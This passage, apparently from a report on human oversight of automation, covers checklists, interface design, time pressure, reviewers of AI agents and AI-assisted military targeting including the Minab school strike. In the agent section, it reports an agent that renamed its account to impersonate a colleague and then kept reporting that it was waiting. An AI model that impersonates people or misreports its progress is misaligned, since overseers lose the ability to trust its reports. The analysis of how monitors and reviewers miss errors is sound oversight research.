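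Mosier and her colleagues also had some crews carry out the steps from memory, and concluded that this too discourages people from gathering information. Both drill and electronic lists can therefore take a crew quickly through a procedure without making anyone ask whether it is the right one. A safer electronic list would have the crew read the engine instruments before it recommended a shutdown. This would take a few seconds, which a crew with a damaged engine at cruising altitude can usually spare.

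### Which overseers can use a checklist?

This evidence suggests a rule. A crisis checklist helps when people recognise the situation, when the authors of the list foresaw it, and when the situation lasts longer than the reading. In terms of the intervention window, the last condition is

time to recognise + time to find the list + time to read and act < intervention window.

Checklist writers can slightly reduce how much a team must diagnose and read. Arriaga's set included lists for dangerously low blood pressure and low oxygen of unknown cause, so a team needed to recognise only the symptom. Gates shorten the reading. But using a list takes at least a glance at a page, and a driver with two seconds to act doesn't have time for that.

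| Overseer's task | Recognisable? | Foreseeable? | Time to read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting faulty equipment at a change of shift | Yes, if the old shift knows of the fault | Yes | Yes |
| Treating a cardiac arrest in theatre | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a colleague reads aloud |
| Responding to a known control-room alarm that leaves ten minutes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Landing an airliner after both engines fail at 2,800 feet | Yes | Yes, though Airbus did not | Only for a short list |
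| Finding a new kind of fault in an automated plant | Often not | No | Perhaps |
| Stopping a car that drifts at roadworks | Yes, once it drifts | Yes | No |
| Doubting the missile warning that led to the Tornado's loss | Hardly | Yes, from earlier tests | No |

Tasks that would suit a checklist if there were time to use one are candidates for memory items, which are actions people learn by heart. The driver has to know to grip the wheel and brake, and a missile crew has to know how to cease fire. Au's results suggest keeping such actions few and testing people on them without notice, since pilots who revise for a scheduled test may remember much less a few months later.

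Overseers of fast systems can also use a routine checklist before the machine starts. It could remind a driver to check the route for roadworks, or a Patriot crew to review which friendly aircraft are due.

Reviewers who check a machine's decisions one by one usually have time to read a checklist, and they can use it routinely without waiting for a warning sign. The list would have to name specific evidence to look at, because the word "Verify" alone on the screen made no detectable difference to Skitka's students. Even a good list adds to the workload. In the earlier example of 40 decisions an hour, a reviewer who needs one minute for each is busy for 40 minutes. A checklist that adds 30 seconds to every review fills the whole hour, and the employer then needs a second reviewer or a slower machine.

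## Can interface design do what training cannot?

Unlike a checklist, which adds reading to the overseer's work, a good display can reduce that work. It can also show the first sign of trouble earlier, which can help in some cases where even a perfectly trained overseer would otherwise be too late. But a display also passes on the machine's mistakes.

### How a display saves time

The most direct way an interface can help is to reveal the problem sooner. McGuirl and Sarter (2002), in *Presenting in-flight icing information*, describe a system then under development that would show pilots when ice began to form, how it was building up and how it was affecting the aircraft's handling. They compared visual cues with cues that pilots could feel, since the latter might reach a pilot who was looking elsewhere.

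A few seconds of extra warning can help more than training. In the time test's invented example with a five-second window, training raised the success rate from 8% to 25%. A display that revealed the problem five seconds sooner would raise the rate to 50% without training and 76% with it. But earlier warnings usually rest on weaker evidence, so they produce more false alarms. People tend to respond slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that is often false, and so lose the extra time.

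A display can also show what the machine has and hasn't detected. If the windscreen of the Tesla that crashed in 2016 had outlined every vehicle the car detected, the driver could have noticed that the white truck had no outline.

When several alarms sound at once, the system can rank them so the crew doesn't have to work out which matters most. Designers can also grade a single alarm by how likely the problem is, for example amber for a possible collision and red for a probable one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect cockpit alerts, calls for more research into such alarms.

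Designers can go further and have the machine recommend an action. Pilots in the simulator experiments of the early 1980s spent more than half of their response time deciding what to do. An instruction to follow might save most of that time, even in an emergency they had never practised. But deciding is also when a pilot might notice that the machine is wrong.

### Good and bad advice about ice

Ice on either the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. Pilots push the control column forward for a wing stall and pull it back for a tail stall, so a wrong diagnosis can be worse than no diagnosis.

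In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the system's diagnosis, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Without an aid, pilots stalled 30% of the time. Correct advice cut this to 18%, but wrong advice raised it to 89%. Wrong advice did the most harm when it came as a command, and when the pilots were unfamiliar with that kind of icing.

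These figures give a rough idea of how reliable such an aid has to be. If p is the share of its advice that is correct, then

stall rate with the aid = 18% × p + 89% × (1 − p).

The stall rate is below 30% only if the aid is right more than about 83% of the time. An aid that was right 95% of the time would cut stalls to about 22%, but one that was right 75% of the time would raise them to about 36%. The calculation assumes that pilots treat the advice the same way regardless of its reliability, but they would probably check a very reliable aid less, so its rare errors could do more harm.

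Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be better unless the aid is perfectly reliable. With a status display, the pilot still has to decide how to act on the diagnosis, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as the diagnosis implies. Making that decision takes up some of the time that a command would have saved.

Wrong advice has done similar damage in other fast tasks. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira et al., 2007), people made targeting decisions under time pressure. They were right 89% of the time without the aid and 70% when its advice was wrong. Even if correct advice had always led to a correct decision, the aid would have needed to be right more than 63% of the time to improve accuracy.

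Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but did significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. They were also more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. They seem to have noticed the aid's failings but been unable to make up for them.

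### Showing how sure the machine is

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 83% of the time still can't tell whether its latest advice is right. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a remedy on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling icing. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continuously updated indication of its confidence.

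The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. That could be especially valuable when time is short, because a pilot who has begun the wrong recovery may have only one chance to switch to the right one. All of these pilots were qualified to teach others, so the display helped them beyond what their expertise already provided.

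*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 72 physicians who had already taken a course on AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, along with a confidence rating and a coloured light for each case.

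According to the registered plan from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the system averaged the ratings to set the light's color. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who had the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anything from trivial to large. In the team's earlier trial, partly wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians trained to use AI by 11.6 points. If the two trials are comparable, the signals would recover about two-thirds of that loss.

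The result is evidence for adding design to training, but it can't show which works better. The plan required every participant to have had at least ten hours of instruction in using a language model, including practice in evaluating its output. The signals helped physicians who had already had that instruction, and they might have helped untrained physicians more, less or just as much. The session also lasted about 75 minutes, or more than 12 minutes a case, so the physicians had far longer to act on a red light than a pilot or driver would.

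The design works only if the light is accurate. Accuracy was fairly easy to achieve in this trial because the researchers had inserted the errors on purpose and the models only had to recognise them. A language model's own mistakes may be harder for similar models to spot, since they can share the same gaps. One of the three models that rated the advice, GPT-5.1, had also produced the original recommendations. If all three were confidently wrong about a dangerous diagnosis, the physician would see a green light beside it.

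An invented example shows how much alerts matter for an overseer with a heavy load. Suppose a system makes 400 decisions in ten hours, 40 of them wrong, and each takes three minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. If a red light appears on 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, it flags 32 errors and 36 correct decisions. The overseer can review those 68 in under three and a half hours, but the other eight errors get through. If the light flagged only half of the wrong decisions, 20 would get through, and the overseer would have no warning that the light had become less reliable. An overseer who checks only the red cases has learned to wait for an alert, the habit that produces omission errors.

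An organisation could guard against this by having overseers review a random sample of the unflagged decisions. Reviewing 20 would take an hour, and a run of errors among them would show that the light was failing.

### Why explanations often disappoint

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explaining a machine's advice often makes the system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or demanding can reinforce misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

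An explanation helps only if checking it is easier than checking the answer from scratch. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research that found people overtrusted output more when it was harder to verify. A long technical explanation gives the overseer more to verify, while a short one may be easy to follow but omit the fact that would have exposed the error. The review therefore recommends designs that get people to verify the advice independently.

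The form of the explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked without AI support, and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

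Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis alone. These gains are only limited evidence that explanations help people catch errors. When both the diagnosis and the supporting text were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the diagnosis alone 30.6% of the time. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage for the step-by-step version in cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong.

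The ranked list did worst. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% of the time if the accompanying explanation was correct and 80% if it was incorrect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

Explanations also take time to read. The bare output averaged 63 words, the step-by-step reasoning 189 and the list 209. At four words a second, they take about 16, 47 and 52 seconds to read. A radiologist can usually spare the extra half-minute, but an overseer with a ten-second window couldn't finish even the shortest version.

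### Making people think first

Designers can withhold the machine's answer until the person has had a chance to think. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. They began in fields like medicine, where a doctor might have to pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative diagnosis before accepting one.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 199 members of the public to test three ways of delaying an AI's advice. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

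When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. The forcing designs cut this to 48% and raised the rate of correct choices from 8% to 27%. But people without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all questions, people using forcing designs found the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Forcing must therefore have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, which it usually was. The design would be more useful in work where following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

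People don't necessarily like the interfaces that help them. In the same experiment, those who trusted the system more and wanted to use it again tended to do worse when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often find the most effective forcing designs frustrating, and that too much friction adds to their mental load. An employer that chose an interface based on staff preference could easily pick a less effective one.

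For fast systems, the main problem is the delay. The hypothetical overseer with a ten-second median response time responds in time in 98.6% of cases if the window is 30 seconds. A mandatory five-second pause lowers this to 96.7%, a small loss if the pause improves decisions. With a ten-second window, the same pause cuts the rate from 50% to 8%. A 30-second wait like the one in the meal experiment would make it impossible to respond in time with either window.

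### Deadlines and reliance on AI

Under time pressure, people may rely on a machine because they can't check it, or fall back on their own first answer because they can't take in its advice. Experimenters have found both. To separate the effect of the deadline from that of the task, they give people the same problems with and without a time limit.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 members of the public choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying written rules. Each person had 20 minutes. Half saw a clock counting down the session and a second clock for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best medicine 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the table, a second-best answer counts as half right, and "poor advice"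 means any recommendation other than the best medicine.

| Result | Saw advice first | Answered first, then saw advice | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without clocks | 77% | 79% | 66% |
| Score with clocks | 74% | 76% | 51% |
| Poor advice followed without clocks | 41% | 36% | – |
| Poor advice followed with clocks | 59% | 44% | – |
| Seconds per puzzle without clocks | 76 | 79 | 86 |
| Seconds per puzzle with clocks | 41 | 55 | 44 |

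Showing people the advice first and making them answer first produced similar results when there was no clock. Adding a clock led people who saw the advice first to follow much more of the poor advice, while those who had to answer first followed only slightly more. Making people answer first therefore helped most under time pressure, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

Which design is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, while someone who answered first would finish about 22 puzzles and earn about 17 points. But the person who saw the advice first would also follow poor advice about seven times, compared with about four for the other. The first design might suit a service with a long queue where errors are minor, while the second might suit a hospital.

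In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off between five-minute blocks. People who had been timed kept working in much the same way after the clock disappeared. If overseers do the same, the shortcuts they learn when busy could persist even when they have time to check properly.

Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who over-relied on the AI tended to do so throughout a session. On hard puzzles under time pressure, making these people answer before seeing the AI's advice raised their score from 55% to 70%, but it did not make the others more accurate. A system could therefore slow down only the people who need it. This analysis was exploratory, so the idea would need testing before an employer relied on it.

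The effect of a deadline also depends on which step it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before they saw the AI's advice. Having less time to study the problem didn't consistently make people rely on the advice more, but having less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on it less, perhaps because they didn't have time to change their minds.

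Experts under a much tighter deadline showed a milder effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with predictions from a working AI system that made real errors. Each time, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

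Rosbach and colleagues counted how often a wrong prediction led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it, about 7% each. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. When experts did abandon a correct judgement, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the researchers did not test whether chance could explain the gap.

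Across all the images, the deadline made the experts move 54% of the way towards the AI's prediction instead of 48%. If an expert first estimated 20% and the AI predicted 60%, the final answer would be about 42% instead of 39%. This difference usually matters little, but it can matter when the estimate is close to the threshold.

The AI still helped overall. With the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 points when they worked alone and 12.2 with the AI, so taking the display away whenever time was short would have made them less accurate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as the very experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

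### Design compared with training

Skitka's second experiment with students comes closest to comparing training and design directly. An explanation of automation bias reduced commission errors, but the on-screen word "Verify" had no detectable effect. This result favors training only over a very weak design, since the prompt looked the same beside right and wrong instructions and so didn't help students tell them apart.

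Two experiments with professional pilots, however, suggest that interface design can matter more than training. Mosier and her colleagues found that far more pilots shut down the wrong engine with an electronic checklist than with a paper one. In their later experiment with airline crews, a briefing on automation bias had no detectable benefit. The experiments can reasonably be compared because both gave pilots wrong automated information in a simulator, but they used different flights and measures, and neither was large.

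Comparing most of the other results would be misleading. Varied practice helped pilots land after an engine failure, and confidence updates reduced stalls in ice, but the emergencies and the measures of success were different. The physicians' gain of 7.6 points can't be compared with a gain from training, because neither trial with AI-trained physicians included an untrained group.

Training and design may also help with different kinds of failure. Exposure to missed alarms in the Berlin simulator made students much more likely to catch the next one. A confidence light beside the machine's advice can't help with missed alarms, because a machine that has missed a fault gives no advice. The light can help with wrong advice, where practice with missed alarms did not help. An overseer who faces both kinds of failure may need both remedies, or a display that shows the state of the process even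 when the machine has raised no alarm.

None of these experiments compared failure-exposure training with an informative display on the same task. A test would need four groups, given the training, the display, both or neither, and should include faults the automation misses as well as wrong advice. Repeating it with response times limited to 5, 15 and 60 seconds would show whether the display still helps when the trained group has too little time to respond.

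## How well do people oversee AI agents and AI-assisted targeting?

Most of the pilots, doctors and missile crews described so far faced one urgent problem. An AI agent can make hundreds of small decisions an hour, and targeting software can propose strikes faster than staff can verify them. The overseer may have time to check any one decision but not all of them, so the load test is often harder to pass than the time test.

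### More steps than anyone can read

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 22-minute run in which an agent took 98 actions, about one every 13 seconds. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

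An overseer who took ten seconds to read each action would have spent 16 of those 22 minutes reading. Four such agents would require 65 minutes of reading every 22 minutes, enough to occupy three people. Four agents per person is plausible, since Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who mostly runs three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks in when needed.

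Checking only the end of a run takes less time, but the error may have occurred much earlier. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before its effect became visible was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it.

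The intervention window for an agent's mistake can therefore be long. In a 22-minute run, those medians would give an attentive reader up to 15 minutes. But the window closes at once if the mistake can't be undone, such as a payment or a leaked file. The reader also has to find the evidence in the log. Wang and colleagues excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters each because nobody reads that much in one pass. Reading one at four words a second would take over two hours.

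### How often people approve

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure to explain replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% of the commands were safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

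The company's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This looks like a decline in vigilance, but testers who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth request, which could explain some of the drop.

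The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers working with their own files may be more careful. But even if developers refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. The agent's developer had designed it to wait for approval, but these users let it act unless they vetoed an action.

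The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They may often do so because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, people seem to read plans, which come up rarely and concern what they want done. An organisation might get better oversight by asking people a few substantial questions than many small ones. But approving a plan can't prevent later mistakes. In 34 of Wang's 95 failed runs, the error arose while an agent was carrying out a step.

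### Confident reviewers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they have time to check an agent's work. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct piece of code, one with a defect that the automatic checks reported, and one with a "silent" defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

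In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the person did more than the required automatic check, but in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the person looked at the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

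The most common difficulty was therefore deciding what to test, which a course might be able to teach. Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so employers hiring overseers should probably care more about whether candidates can do the underlying work.

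Typing was a poor sign of careful review. When people fixed a silent defect, they had spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. An employer who monitored keystrokes could reward reviewers who miss defects.

### How long does one failure keep people careful?

People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single correct task can undo the effect of a visible failure.

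However, the 11 cases came from just six people. Overall, people fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before a visible failure and 40% of those they met after one. If the failure had made people more careful and the effect had then worn off, the six should have returned to about 39%, but they fell to 9%. Three more fixes would have brought them to 36%. Much of the contrast therefore comes from an unusually bad result in a tiny group, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

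The Berlin experiment on failure-exposure training suggests the opposite. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training usually caught the next missed alarm, even after the aid had handled nine faults correctly. The type of failure may explain the difference. The Berlin aid had failed silently, which gave students a reason to look when nothing seemed wrong. In the programming experiment, automatic checks flagged the failure, and people may have learned that the checks catch bad code. If so, training for people who oversee agents should include defects that pass every check.

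### Faster review without better review

A better display might reduce reading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this at Microsoft in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser.

With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots, people missed small errors that mattered. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, someone ordering a pizza and side dishes believed a log that listed three items in the cart, when the cart contained two.

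The researchers then compared several kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the approach was sensible, but not that the agent read the wrong price.

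The final version of the display showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a useful gain in accuracy.

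Faster review still helps when there is too much work to check, because a reviewer can cover more of it while catching about the same share of errors. But an overconfident reviewer may use the saved time to run more agents instead of checking more of the agents' work.

### Overseers who know less than the machine

The programmers could in principle have found every defect, but other overseers have to judge answers in fields they don't know. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, a language model from 2023, before answering. They knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of each person's four questions.

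Before the conversation, half the participants read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. The researchers hoped this would counter confirmation bias.

| | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the model | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who read both arguments, then questioned the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

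Reading both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but it made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. That last result came from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the meal experiment, where designs that made people think first also helped mainly when the AI was wrong.

People spent about seven minutes on each question. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to research 48 questions for about 20 minutes each after seeing GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%.

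Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75% without the 16 hours of research, and the participants did not beat that score. The research also made people in both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The score from always agreeing is a useful benchmark for any oversight arrangement.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and current models know far more than GPT-4 did, so a non-expert today would probably find it even harder to add anything by checking.

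### Three months of reading conversations

Short experiments can't show what happens when oversight becomes someone's routine work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. If every student had one conversation a week, that minimum would have covered about a quarter of the conversations.

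The tutors had no urgent deadlines and found the workload manageable, but they called the task "boring" and "like a chore". They also couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

In the ninth week, the researchers added interface features that let tutors filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other and message students directly. They also revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' earlier comments. The filter made the work less monotonous and the tutors liked sharing conversations, but they still doubted that their work had much effect.

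Their doubt was reasonable, because that revision was the only time anyone used their comments to change the assistant. A better interface can't make up for an organisation that does little with its overseers' reports. Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work but didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught, so it remains unclear whether more interesting work also improves oversight.

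### Has anyone trained people to oversee agents?

None of these studies trained one group of people to oversee agents and compared them with an untrained group. Recchia's first experiment gave everyone tips on questioning the model, so it can't show whether the tips helped.

The programming experiment came closest to measuring a gain from training. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were better at recognising a defect, and their checks seemed better aimed, though no more frequent. One participant who had expected to pass all three tasks failed one and checked more thoroughly afterwards.

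This is encouraging, since one round of feedback takes very little time. But everyone received the feedback, so some or all of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. People's average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. A proper test would give feedback to only half the participants and test everyone again some weeks later. It should also include plenty of correct code, to see whether the training makes people waste time on it.

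### A thousand targets in a day

Military staff face a similar problem of volume, with far worse consequences. The American military uses the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Just Security quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration describing "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", or about one target every three minutes.

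These rates don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and can prepare target lists before a war. If verifying a target took, say, 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. That would require about 21 people working around the clock for one day, which a large military could manage if its commanders made it a priority.

Supporters of these systems argue that speed is a military advantage in itself. A mobile missile launcher, for example, may have moved before a slower process reaches a decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage, according to Good Morning America (2026). In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) said advanced AI can sift large datasets faster than any analyst alone, and often more accurately. Stanley also described the alternative, in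 which analysts swivel between eight disconnected screens and assemble PowerPoint slides, slow human work that also produces mistakes.

Critics doubt that people can keep up with AI-assisted targeting. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

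### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, most of them children.

The fullest account of why the Iranian primary school was attacked comes from American press reports about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, summarised in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The US military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

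The evidence for AI's part in the strike is much weaker than the evidence that American forces used AI in the campaign.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| US forces used advanced AI tools in the campaign | Confirmed by the commander of US Central Command |
| AI contributed to work in Maven on 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stated in a sworn Pentagon declaration |
| Outdated intelligence led to the Minab strike | Reported from officials' accounts of the inquiry |
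| Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven | Reported from the same accounts |
| Maven recommended the school site as a target | Reported by Bloomberg |
| The strike would not have happened without AI | Not established |

Retired general David Petraeus says he believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved. When the press reported the findings in September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. The title of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* indicates that even some of the politicians who supervise the military lacked basic facts about how it uses AI.

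If the reports are right, the military's incorrect record of the site was a bigger problem than lack of time. The military had about seven years to correct it. The pace of the first day may have removed a last chance to notice the mistake, but someone with an extra hour and the same database could still have approved the strike.

Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Staff who took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was current would have made an omission error. Training could help with this misunderstanding, because what the software checks is a simple fact. But staff who knew it would still have needed another way to find out how old the data was.

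Keating describes a second case, in which an analyst using AI produced an "entirely false" report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Someone caught the error in time, but only after American forces had begun preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. The public account doesn't explain how the error was caught, so the case offers little guidance on what to teach.

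### Checking targets against something else

After Minab, Palantir changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, Keating reports. Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software can compare thousands of old records with recent satellite images much faster than people can. But it can compare only the information it has access to, so an automatic review of the main database would not have found the 2019 note unless someone had first connected that database to the system that held the note.

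Some members of Congress want people to do more of the verification. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI for five years after the bill becomes law. Missile defence would be exempt. The requirement would give staff more work, so commanders would have to assign more people or approve fewer strikes.

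A second source might not have saved the school either. The error in the military's old classification of the site did not depend on AI, and a commander who checked the target against that record would have found a match. A second source can catch such an error only if it is up to date and independent of the first, whether or not it uses AI.

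## When should the decision be taken out of the overseer's hands?

If even a well-trained overseer would usually be too late, an organisation has three options left. It can automate the response, slow the process down, or have people make the decision before the machine starts.

All three change what happens when the overseer does nothing. On the Airbus A350, for example, the crew gets an alert if the cabin loses pressure. If they don't react within 15 seconds, the autopilot starts a rapid descent, according to *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, a paper from IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation. Alert pilots can start the descent sooner, and the plane still descends if the pilots have passed out from lack of oxygen. This works because descending is nearly always the right response to lost pressure. Automating a response is much harder when the right action depends on what has gone wrong.

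### Nuclear plants and the 30-minute rule

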